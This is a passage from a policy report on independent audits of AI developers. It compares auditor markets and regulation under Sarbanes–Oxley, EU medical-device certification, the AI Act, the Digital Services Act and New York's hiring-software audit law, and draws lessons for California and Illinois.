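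Another substitute is to plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical scheme in which the person commissioning the checks secretly changes something at random and sees whether the checker reports it. An overseer could similarly plant a gap in a developer's test records, or a weakness in a copy of its monitoring software, and count how many auditors find it. The overseer would then know the right answer, which it needs in order to pay auditors for accuracy. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but a bonus for finding planted faults might be lawful there if it were the same whether the developer passed or failed. However, the developer would have to help plant the fault and could tip off the auditor, and auditors might become good at finding only the sort of fault that overseers think to plant.

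Tamper-evident records address a different weakness, that the audited company usually produces the evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records of an AI agent's actions by who could have falsified them. An agent's own account gets the lowest grade, followed by logs that its provider controls. Logs that would reveal any later change rank higher, and records made inside secure hardware, like the enclave in AVERI's pilot with Google, rank highest. A second auditor can verify such records without repeating the test. A genuine record can still mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a web-monitoring system that stopped reading long pages at about eight megabytes, so its records of those pages were accurate but covered only the beginning. They want every record to state what it leaves out.

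AI agents could make re-checks much cheaper, but the re-checks add little unless the agents make different mistakes from the first auditor. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's paper, *n* auditors whose mistakes have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten agents that share an underlying model and whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent auditors, and adding more such agents would never bring the total above two. A human re-checker, or an agent built on another company's model, could add more to the first agent's audit than the other nine agents together.

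Credit ratings can be checked against whether borrowers default. AI audits mostly can't be checked this way, because serious AI incidents are rarer and one incident after a clean audit could be bad luck. A regulator could still compare each audit with the incidents the developer later reports, and ask the auditor to explain why it missed anything it should have caught.

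## Do stricter entry rules improve auditors or cause shortages?

Certification did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest, but governments still tend to respond to bad audits by tightening the rules on who may audit. California has begun to do this for AI, with a register of auditors and a stricter voluntary credential.

Tighter rules usually reduce the number of auditors, at least for a while. This is an improvement if the careless ones have left, but a loss if competent small firms have left because they couldn't afford the paperwork. The number can also fall because competent auditors are still waiting for official approval, in which case it should recover. Evidence from listed companies in the US and medical device makers in the EU helps to distinguish these cases, because both already had to hire outside checkers when governments tightened the rules for those checkers.

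### Who left after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

American accounting firms used to supervise themselves, mainly by reviewing one another's work. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect every firm that audits a listed company. The board began with limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003. From 2004 it inspected firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms every three years.

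DeFond and Lennox (2011) found in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* that more than 600 firms with fewer than 100 listed clients then left this part of the market. The firms that left had more often avoided peer reviews or failed to follow the board's rules than those that stayed, and had received more severe reports from peer reviewers and inspectors. Their former clients then became more likely to receive a going-concern opinion, an auditor's warning that a company may not survive the next year. DeFond and Lennox took this as a sign that the replacements audited better, and concluded that inspections had given low-quality auditors a reason to leave.

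Some of this evidence may have other explanations. A firm that plans to leave has little reason to follow the board's rules, so its violations may have resulted from the decision to leave. A new auditor also knows a company less well than the old one did and may issue a warning out of caution. The severe peer reviews are harder to explain in these ways.

*Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, by Fargher, Jiang and Yu, compared the small audit firms that left between 2002 and 2004 with the small firms that took over from them. It used two measures based on clients' accounts. The first was discretionary accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that rests on its managers' own estimates, such as how many customers will eventually pay. Large accruals suggest that an auditor let managers flatter the results. The second was how often clients later had to correct their published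 accounts. The paper did not find that the departing firms were worse than their replacements on these measures.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. DeFond and Lennox mostly measured whether auditors followed proper procedure, and an auditor with untidy files can still reach the right conclusion. Accruals and corrections are closer to what investors care about, but they are noisy enough that they could hide a real difference in quality.

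The cost of being inspected may also explain part of the disagreement. Suppose an accounting firm makes $20,000 a year from each listed client, and dealing with the regulator costs any firm $60,000 a year. A careless firm would have to spend another $80,000 to bring its work up to standard.

| Listed clients | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Leaves | Leaves |
| 5 | Stays | Leaves |
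| 10 | Stays | Stays and improves |

Inspection separates careful firms from careless ones only in the middle row. A careful firm with two clients leaves because it has too few to cover the cost, however good its work is. If most of the 600 leavers had only one or two listed clients, they would have been an ordinary mix of careful and careless firms, which is roughly what Fargher and colleagues found. If many had five or more, the leavers would have been noticeably worse on average than the firms that stayed, as DeFond and Lennox found.

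A regulator can also improve auditors without driving any out. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) measured how far share prices moved for a given earnings surprise, on the theory that investors react more strongly to figures they trust. The reaction grew for companies whose auditors came under inspection, compared with US-listed foreign companies whose auditors were not yet inspected.

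Gipper and colleagues also found a stronger reaction among the clients of small auditors. The PCAOB inspected these auditors at different times over three years, which helps separate the effect of inspections from that of other parts of the act. Gipper and colleagues do not claim that the benefits exceeded the costs. Gipper held a research fellowship at the PCAOB, and Leuz advised it.

Duguay and colleagues showed that the act also caused a temporary shortage of auditors for private companies and nonprofits. All three explanations for a falling count therefore have some support in the American case.

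### How Europe ran short of certifiers

An EU manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body to sell any but the lowest-risk medical devices. A notified body is a private or public organisation that a member state has designated to check products before sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body. *New Medical Technology Regulatory Systems*, from the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe, reports that notified bodies were plentiful under the rules of the 1990s and that capacity was rarely a problem.

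In 2010 French regulators discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system, but the company knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the substitution. A dishonest AI developer could mislead its auditor in much the same way.

The scandal led EU governments and the European Commission to agree a joint plan in 2012 for stricter designation and control. The number of notified bodies fell by about 30 per cent between 2012 and 2016, as governments withdrew some designations and other bodies gave up the work voluntarily. Some kept their designation but lost the right to certify certain products, so the drop probably understates the loss of capacity. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, says that the quality of the notified bodies rose. Its members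 had little reason to praise the reform, because they faced the resulting scarcity, but the association gives no measurements. It also doesn't say whether the bodies that withdrew voluntarily were poor at the job or just small.

A new Medical Devices Regulation raised the standard again. Existing notified bodies had to reapply for designation, starting in November 2017. Manufacturers had to get new certificates for devices already on sale and supply more clinical evidence for them. The regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of COVID-19. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the device rules, acknowledges that the number of designated bodies was then "very low" and that this created bottlenecks.

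The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) has followed the backlog for the Commission through regular surveys of every notified body. Its running totals show how far certificates lagged behind applications:

| End of | Notified bodies | Applications for device certificates | First-time device certificates issued |
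|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 39 | 12,125 | 2,910 |
| December 2023 | 45 | 19,368 | 4,177 |
| December 2024 | 51 | 27,830 | 6,795 |
| December 2025 | 53 | 31,101 | 9,259 |

Of the 53 bodies in the last row, 52 can certify medical devices and one handles only diagnostic tests, which have their own regulation. The gap between the last two columns is larger than the queue, because the application count includes requests to change existing certificates and applications that a body refused or a manufacturer withdrew. A few bodies changed how they count, which lowered some later totals. Even so, manufacturers filed about 15,700 applications between March 2023 and December 2024, while notified bodies issued fewer than 4,000 first-time certificates.

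The EU responded by extending its deadlines. In March 2023 it allowed older devices to stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class and certain conditions. It extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests in 2022 and again in 2024, in some cases to the end of 2029. The Commission now describes the extensions as a short-term solution that could not fix the underlying problems.

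### What the extra time did to the certifiers

Certifiers had been in short supply, but in 2025 they ran short of work. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that members of Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, laid off staff, cutting their own assessors by 8 per cent and subcontractors by 21 per cent, the first fall in more than a decade. Team-NB blamed a drop in submissions, which it expects to continue until the EU votes on the simplified rules, and warned that some bodies might close. Manufacturers have good reason to wait, because their deadlines are still some way off and the new rules might make certificates cheaper.

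The Austrian institute's figures are milder. Across all 53 notified bodies, total staff fell by 1 per cent in the second half of 2025. The number of in-house assessors rose by 4 per cent, while the number of contract assessors fell by 11 per cent. The survey's full coverage and short six-month period may account for some of the difference. In both sets of figures, contractors lost the most work.

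The slowdown in certificates is smaller than the growth rates suggest. Team-NB's total for the two regulations doubled in 2023 and again in 2024, then grew by only 45 per cent in 2025, from 11,292 to 16,453. These must be running totals, because the Austrian institute counted only about 19,400 certificates issued by all bodies since the start. On that basis, Team-NB's members added roughly 5,200 certificates in 2025, against about 5,600 the year before, which is nearly the same pace from a larger base.

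By then manufacturers accounted for much of the delay. The Austrian institute found that 48 of the 52 device certifiers were accepting new clients, and that 48 had manufacturers asking to submit their technical files late. Team-NB says that 65 per cent of submitted device files lack at least half the required information, and a certifier cannot start its review until the file is complete. Team-NB's members are certifiers, so it has an interest in blaming manufacturers, but the certifiers' readiness to take new clients supports its account.

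A second rush seems likely. At 22 of the 52 certifiers, fewer than a quarter of clients with old certificates had finished moving their devices to new ones. Team-NB estimates that training an assessor takes 12 to 18 months, so someone who starts in December 2026 will be ready between December 2027 and June 2028, around or after the first deadline. Extending a deadline gives certifiers time to catch up but also takes away the work that pays for their staff.

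The Commission concluded in its evaluation that the device rules had improved safety, but at high and often disproportionate cost. It also found that some innovative and niche devices had become harder to obtain, and that slow designation of notified bodies was one cause of the limited capacity. These bodies interpreted the procedures differently, which made the process unpredictable for manufacturers. New rules described in Mondaq's *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments* require manufacturers to send a standard set of information before getting a quotation, and notified bodies to explain what the quotation covers. Most of these rules apply from February 2027, according to I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*.

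### The AI Act's missing certifiers

The EU built its AI Act on the same system. A high-risk AI system must pass an assessment before sale, and where the law requires an outside assessor, that assessor must be a notified body, according to *Notification* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. Fewer systems need an outside assessor than people often assume. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's national accreditation body, found in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that companies assess their own systems in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement.

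Notified bodies are required mainly for AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems, which identify or classify people by their physical features. A biometrics company can assess itself if it fully applies official European technical standards. Those standards are late, which has added to the demand for certifiers because such companies have to use a notified body until the standards are ready.

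Governments were also slow to choose the authorities that designate certifiers. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. Germany's law implementing the AI Act took effect on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026), almost a year late and four days before the main high-risk duties were originally due to begin.

Team-NB had already warned the Commission in October 2025 that a shortage of bodies to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the law, as Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) reports that the Commission's own consultations found delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies, and missing standards and guidance.

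Those delays were among the reasons for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Self-assessed systems also got more time, so the lack of certifiers cannot have been the only reason. Late standards affected many more companies than the lack of certifiers did.

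There is no dependable public count of the notified bodies designated under the AI Act so far, but there appear to be very few. In March 2026 DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had made it the first certifier accredited for biometric systems under the act. Accreditation recognises that an organisation is competent, but a government still has to designate it before it can issue certificates the law accepts. For medical devices, Team-NB said that designation might not begin until early 2027, which would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the products.

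The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, has the same problem. No member state had designated any notified bodies under it by 8 September 2026, three months before the target date for having enough, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2026).

The EU's remedies for the AI Act partly reflect its experience with medical devices. An organisation can apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for it. Bodies already designated under a product law, including the medical device regulations, may assess AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions. This lets experienced certifiers start before the new procedure is ready. But this period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the duties begin, so any body not yet designated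 under the AI Act would have to stop just as demand was likely to peak.

Demand for AI auditors is uncertain. The Commission's plan to simplify the device rules would also take medical devices out of the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements, only months after the Council and Parliament agreed to keep them in. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, objects in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that this would remove protection for patients. Its members would also lose work. A notified body deciding in 2027 whether to train AI specialists does not know whether the law will still require them a year later. Each postponement or threatened exemption makes hiring in advance riskier.

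Even a large number of notified bodies would add little to the supply of frontier AI auditors. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly and can demand documents, run its own evaluations and impose fines. The 2026 regulation also makes the Commission responsible for assessing systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessment before sale. This avoids the wait for private certifiers if the Commission can hire enough staff.

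### What California should watch for

The American and European cases suggest different remedies for different kinds of decline:

| Why the number of auditors fell | Evidence to look for | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Careless auditors left | Poor inspection records, and tougher opinions from the auditors who replaced them | Keep the rule |
| Competent small auditors left | Work as good as that of the firms that stayed, but few clients | Lower the fixed costs |
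| Competent auditors are waiting | Pending applications and clients who cannot find an auditor | Approve faster, or start the duty later |

Applicants for registration under California's AB 1405 face no examination, so the rule is unlikely to cause a queue, but it also won't keep careless auditors out. The gains that Gipper and colleagues measured came from regular inspections of firms already in the market, while AB 1405 relies mainly on complaints and investigations. A careless auditor whose clients are happy with lenient reports may never face a complaint.

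The rules that apply after registration could still deter good small auditors. A nonprofit such as METR might do only one covered audit a year, yet it would have to keep records for ten years and give up assessing its own earlier work for that client. It would then resemble the careful firm with two clients in the invented example, for which the fixed costs are too high however good its work is. The state's register will list only auditors that applied, so it would not show which ones were deterred. The agency could ask unregistered evaluators why they did not apply.

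The IVO credential in SB 813 sets a stricter test, but developers do not have to hire anyone who holds it, so for now a shortage of holders could not stop anyone from obeying the law. That would change if the legislature passed the bills Governor Newsom has asked for and made independent verification compulsory.

The EU's experience gives little reason to expect California to approve applicants quickly. Five years after the EU began accepting applications under its new medical device regulations, it had 39 designated bodies. California needs far fewer and can copy others' criteria, but its agency has never assessed expertise in AI auditing, and many of the best applicants will have ties to developers that could compromise their independence.

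One way to avoid a repeat of the European shortage is to start the audit duty only when enough qualified auditors exist. The Commission originally proposed a similar approach for the AI Act, linking the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, with a final cut-off date, but the EU chose fixed dates. This kind of trigger protects companies from a duty they can't meet, but it leaves auditors uncertain about when demand will start. It could also give developers a reason to hope that few auditors qualify and to be unhelpful to those that apply, since a shortage would delay the duty.

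California could avoid delaying the audit requirement by temporarily approving evaluators with a record of published frontier testing while the agency examined their applications, much as the EU has done for existing notified bodies. The temporary approval should last beyond the date the requirement takes effect. If a temporary auditor did poor work, the state would need to have someone else repeat it.

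California could also collect data on its auditors, as the EU does. The EU's surveys of notified bodies record applications, refusals, certificates, staff and willingness to take new clients, so outsiders can tell that the delays have partly moved from the certifiers to the manufacturers. For AI auditors, the state could publish how long each application took and why it was refused or withdrawn. Without the reasons, readers couldn't tell whether an applicant was refused for poor technical work or for a past research contract with Anthropic, which would not reflect on the applicant's skill.

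A mistake about one applicant will matter more in California than it did in Washington. When more than 600 small firms left the American market, thousands of accountants remained to take their clients. If five groups apply for the California credential and strict rules exclude two, the other three might have already tested a developer's models and be unable to audit their own work (see "Can a market with so few clients support independent auditors?").

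## What happened where audits of algorithms are already compulsory?

The EU and New York City made audits of algorithms compulsory before an established profession existed to do them, and both requirements took effect in the summer of 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms hire an auditor every year. New York's Local Law 144 requires a yearly audit of software that helps employers choose whom to hire. Neither law is about frontier models, but under both, the companies concerned choose and pay the auditor, as they will in Illinois.

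### Who audits the platforms

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with monthly users equal to at least a tenth of the EU's population, about 45 million people. As Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission decides which services qualify and can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. These services must assess and reduce the risks they create for society, such as spreading illegal content or harming children. They must also pay for a yearly audit covering nearly all their duties under the act.

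The act is stricter about auditors' independence than Illinois law. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years. These rules did not keep out the large accounting firms, whose other business makes conflicts of interest more likely. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* Of the eight social media platforms in that first cycle, only X hired a different firm, the international consultancy FTI Consulting.

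### What the auditors checked

Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first reports and found that auditors avoided deciding what the law means. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. For example, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with users' complaints without undue delay, and Meta defined that as within 72 hours for Facebook. The act also requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content, and Meta took "frequently" to mean seven violations in a year. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Meta that its definition was wrong.

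An Illinois auditor will also check a company against standards the company wrote, because the act requires it. The European case is more troubling because the law set the standard and the auditors still deferred to the platform's interpretation of it.

The auditors also did little testing. EY described inspecting one submission to check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content. Holznagel had hoped for something more like the tests under an earlier German law, in which testers sent many reports and watched what the platform did with them. EY stated that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements, although the act entitled auditors to all relevant data, including data about algorithms.

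Most auditors treated the duty to assess and reduce risks as a matter of paperwork. A platform must do an extra risk assessment before launching a feature that could have a critical effect on those risks. Albert found at least three audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, in which the auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do one but did not say that any particular feature should have had one. The auditors had no settled benchmarks for these duties, so some caution in the first year was reasonable.

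### Why auditors withheld opinions

The European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on a duty if the Commission is already investigating the platform over it. In the first cycle, auditors therefore gave no opinion on how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had handled risks to society. In all, EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's.

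The auditors say they skipped duties because the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert thinks they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds nothing in the act that lets an auditor skip a duty for this reason. EY itself reported that Facebook had cooperated fully.

The auditors' argument would justify withholding opinions in too many cases, because a regulator with legal powers will often know things an auditor does not. An auditor can still report what its own evidence shows, as FTI did at X, which added that it did not mean to prejudge any official proceedings. Because the Commission mostly investigates where it suspects a breach, withholding opinions leaves the public without an independent view on the points that most need one. Albert noted that the Commission had not formally said whether withholding them is acceptable.

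### How X changed its auditor

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over how it managed risks to society. FTI began its audit in March 2024 and finished that August, with a team of ten that included a machine-learning specialist, according to FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024).

FTI gave X negative opinions on both assessing and reducing risks. No other auditor in that cycle gave negative opinions on both. FTI had seen no evidence that X's risk assessments were robust, and it couldn't confirm that X had adjusted its algorithms to the risks it had identified. X judged its safeguards by how much forbidden content users still reported, so it had no measure of what they missed. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not produce it. FTI also gave X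 a negative opinion on protecting minors, because X generally accepted whatever age a user entered.

X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) states that it fixed a faulty help page and promises clearer wording about why users see particular adverts. On the two risk duties, X refused to follow FTI's recommendations because the Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view. Other auditors had also cited open investigations, as a reason to give no opinion. X's objection on minors was more substantial. It argued that the age checks FTI wanted would conflict with the act, which does not require platforms to collect extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor.

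For its next audit X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO's report, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), gave no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including the two on risk on which FTI had given negative opinions. BDO gave a positive opinion on protecting minors after checking that X removes users under 13 and limits the adverts that under-18s see. The published description of its tests, which is partly redacted, does not mention whether a child could get round these controls by lying about their age. X may have improved its controls between the two audits, but the published reports don't show whether it did.

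BDO made no recommendations. X (2025) listed ten findings in its response, all on duties that had not come up during the year, and planned no action on any of them. Its earlier response to FTI had contained at least 37 entries. BDO's overall opinion was negative, but only because it had not examined ten provisions. BDO said the verdict would otherwise have been "positive with comments", and X repeated this in its response.

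The sequence looks like auditor shopping, but FTI may not have wanted to continue, or BDO may have charged less. Albert points out that some other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically. The switch was visible because both reports are public. In Illinois, a developer that dismissed its auditor before receiving a report would not have to tell anyone. Companies could not shop for auditors if auditors were assigned to them (see "Does it help if the audited company does not choose or pay the auditor?").

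FTI stayed in the market. Only X and AliExpress, of the original 19 services, changed auditors for the second cycle. AliExpress started with KPMG but was using FTI by the third cycle, when FTI concluded that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough. Pornhub kept FTI after a negative finding on protecting minors and received another in 2026. These cases suggest that a critical auditor can find and keep clients, although AliExpress could still change auditors next year, as X did.

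Even FTI was more lenient than the regulator about X's advert archive. Platforms must keep a public, searchable archive of the adverts they show. FTI rated X's archive "positive with comments", although it found the archive too hard for an average user to search. X declined to make the changes FTI recommended. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for the archive. X had relied on the audit's conclusions in its defence, but the European Commission (2026) addressed that argument in its decision and still found a breach.

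### Are the results improving?

Auditors give a separate opinion on each obligation. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two cycles:

| Opinion on individual obligations | First cycle (2024) | Second cycle (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work, but the underlying reports are public and anyone could repeat the count. A bigger problem is that the shares leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. A negative opinion can therefore disappear from the figures without any improvement by the platform, as happened with FTI's two negative opinions on X's handling of risk.

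Suppose auditors give opinions on 100 obligations in the first year, and 11 are negative. The Commission then investigates ten of those obligations, including six with negative opinions, and the next year the auditors withhold their opinion on all ten. If the other 90 opinions stay the same, five of them are negative, or about 6 per cent. The share of negative opinions has roughly halved although no platform has changed anything.

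The real fall probably has several causes, including the four platforms audited for the first time in 2025. Auditors also withhold opinions often enough that this could be another cause. On the duty to reduce risks, they reached no conclusion for 17 per cent of the services in the second cycle and a negative one for only 9 per cent.

Auditors were much more willing to criticise platforms where the act requires something specific. For example, platforms must promptly notify people who report content of the decision and how to challenge it. The share of negative opinions on this duty rose from 15 per cent to 43 per cent, while the share on advert archives fell from about 63 per cent to 19 per cent. So the large audit firms do find faults, at least on duties they can check without first deciding what the law requires.

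The overall verdicts are less useful because a single negative opinion makes the whole audit negative. Under this rule, 19 of the 23 services in the second cycle failed overall, including some with only one or two faults. Two other services, Temu and XNXX, owed a first audit but had published none by December 2025.

Reports from the third cycle began to appear in late November 2026, but some were still missing on 1 December, so there are no comparable shares yet. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) finds that auditors again gave no view where regulators were investigating. KPMG gave none on TikTok's protection of minors, transparency and tools for reporting illegal content, because authorities in Brussels or Dublin were examining them. Deloitte left out seven areas at Shein, a Chinese online shop. Auditors have now done this in all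 three cycles, and they leave out more as the Commission enforces the law more actively. The Commission could settle whether this is acceptable in its evaluation of the act, which it aims to finish by November 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

### What became of the researchers who were there first

Before the act, academics, journalists and campaign groups did most of the public checking of platforms, often without the companies' consent. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) cites the Mozilla Foundation's distinction between these "adversarial" audits and "cooperative" ones, which the company commissions and pays for. The act made only cooperative audits compulsory.

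Terzis and colleagues warned that traditional audit firms would take over the field. They were right about the contracts, since none of the auditors Albert and Holznagel name is a university or campaign group. But platforms had not been paying researchers for audits, so researchers didn't lose that work.

Independent researchers' access to platforms did shrink, but much of that happened before the audits began. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political adverts. The same month AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, said it had ended a project on Instagram's ranking of posts after a threat from Facebook. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in early 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow posts on its platforms, in August 2024, during the first audit period. No one has shown that the audit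 requirement influenced that decision, and Meta had begun to neglect the tool years earlier.

In the one clear case of someone using the audits as a reason to refuse outside scrutiny, it was the regulator, the European Commission, that refused, not a platform. A journalist had asked the Commission for X's 2023 risk assessment. According to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, the Commission refused because of X's commercial interests and the Commission's own investigation, and later added that it had to protect the independent audit. The Ombudsman found maladministration. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that she confirmed the finding on 7 May after the Commission failed to follow her recommendations. Because the audit was an extra argument, the Commission would probably have refused without it.

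The act also gave researchers new rights. Eligible researchers can use a platform's public data, and those approved by national regulators can request internal data. Researchers could not use the second right until long after the audits began. X reported in September 2024 that regulators had not yet begun approving researchers, and BDO found no such requests to X up to the end of June 2025. The Commission adopted the detailed rules only in July 2025, according to Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. By then, the audit firms had finished one full cycle and were completing a second.

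Auditors did little to defend researchers' access to data. KPMG counted no negative opinions on this access in the second audit cycle, partly because auditors had done limited testing and partly because of open investigations. BDO was among the auditors that gave no opinion on the duty to give researchers access to public data. The Commission found X in breach of that duty, as Fabbri (2026) describes in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*.

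The European Commission has since accepted a plan under which X will give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to collect it automatically. An outside auditor will check the changes, and this time X must carry out all of the auditor's recommendations. A board of national regulators still considered the audit arrangements insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*.

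Outside groups have meanwhile kept finding problems on the platforms. Alaphilippe (2026) says in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission relied on several packages of evidence from civil-society organisations in its case against X. He works at EU DisinfoLab, which studies disinformation, so he has a stake in the claim, but the decision he describes is public. Meta's 2026 risk assessment cites Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, which found almost 60 fraudulent pages that had bought more than 570 adverts on Facebook and Instagram.

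On this evidence, the requirement has not displaced much outside research. The stronger complaint is that platforms have paid large firms for three rounds of audits, while researchers waited more than two years for their main new right and must find their own funding to use it. A better test would compare the number of independent studies of the covered platforms before and after 2023 with the same figures for smaller platforms, but it would have to allow for the access that Facebook and Twitter withdrew beforehand.

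### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit is narrow and mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

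Small specialists such as BABL AI and Holistic AI entered this market, along with employment consultancies such as DCI Consulting. Large accounting firms had less reason to compete for work that required little staff. The city's rules let employers share an audit that pools data from several users of the same software, so the seller can buy one audit for many customers. This lowers the cost of complying, but hundreds of employers may then need only a handful of audits.

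Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. Even if each report came from a different employer, fewer than 5 per cent had published one.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. It covers a tool only if the output replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Assistance counts as substantial only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and one can claim exemption by saying its recruiters weigh all factors equally. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer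 without an audit is breaking the law or exempt from it.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software sellers. People in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered themselves exempt.

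The city did little to test such claims. According to *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Candidates rarely know which software rejected them, so the low number is weak evidence of compliance. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to test it, operators sent 75 per cent of the calls to the wrong place. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

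The fines look small but can add up because each day of use counts as a separate violation. The first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, so a year with one unaudited tool could cost more than $500,000. Employers still had little to fear because the city was unlikely to catch them, and publishing an audit was also risky. A ratio of 0.75 is below the four-fifths level that US regulators use as a rough sign of discrimination, so a rejected candidate's lawyer might use it as evidence.

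A market like this gives auditors little reason to hire or train. An honest auditor can also lose clients who choose to buy no audit, an option X never had under the European law. Some hiring companies had invited scrutiny before the New York law existed. For example, pymetrics, which sold recruitment games, paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to examine its software in a study published in 2021. That study was much broader than the calculation of selection rates that the law requires. Nobody seems to have measured whether the law made such studies rarer, but the low number of published audits suggests that it had little influence on most employers in either direction.

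### Why one law built a market and the other barely did

The main difference between the EU and New York is who decides whether a company is covered. The European Commission publishes a list of platforms that must buy an audit, so a missing report is obvious. Zalando and Amazon challenged their listing in court and lost at first instance. In New York, an employer could decide privately that the law did not apply to it and avoid paying for an audit.

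Illinois is closer to the European model. The state will publish a list of large developers, and it is much easier to determine whether a developer has trained a model above the computing threshold than how heavily a recruiter relies on software. So developers will probably buy the audits, as the platforms did. A law that covered every business using AI would be more likely to fail as New York's did, particularly if the state relied on complaints to find violations.

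Steady demand did not produce specialised auditors in Europe. The platforms had to buy audits that covered dozens of duties and ran to hundreds of pages, and the large firms could supply them quickly in a form that company lawyers recognised. The smaller New York audits left more room for specialists, but few employers bought them. An Illinois audit will resemble the European ones in its breadth and its focus on procedures, which favours the accounting firms.

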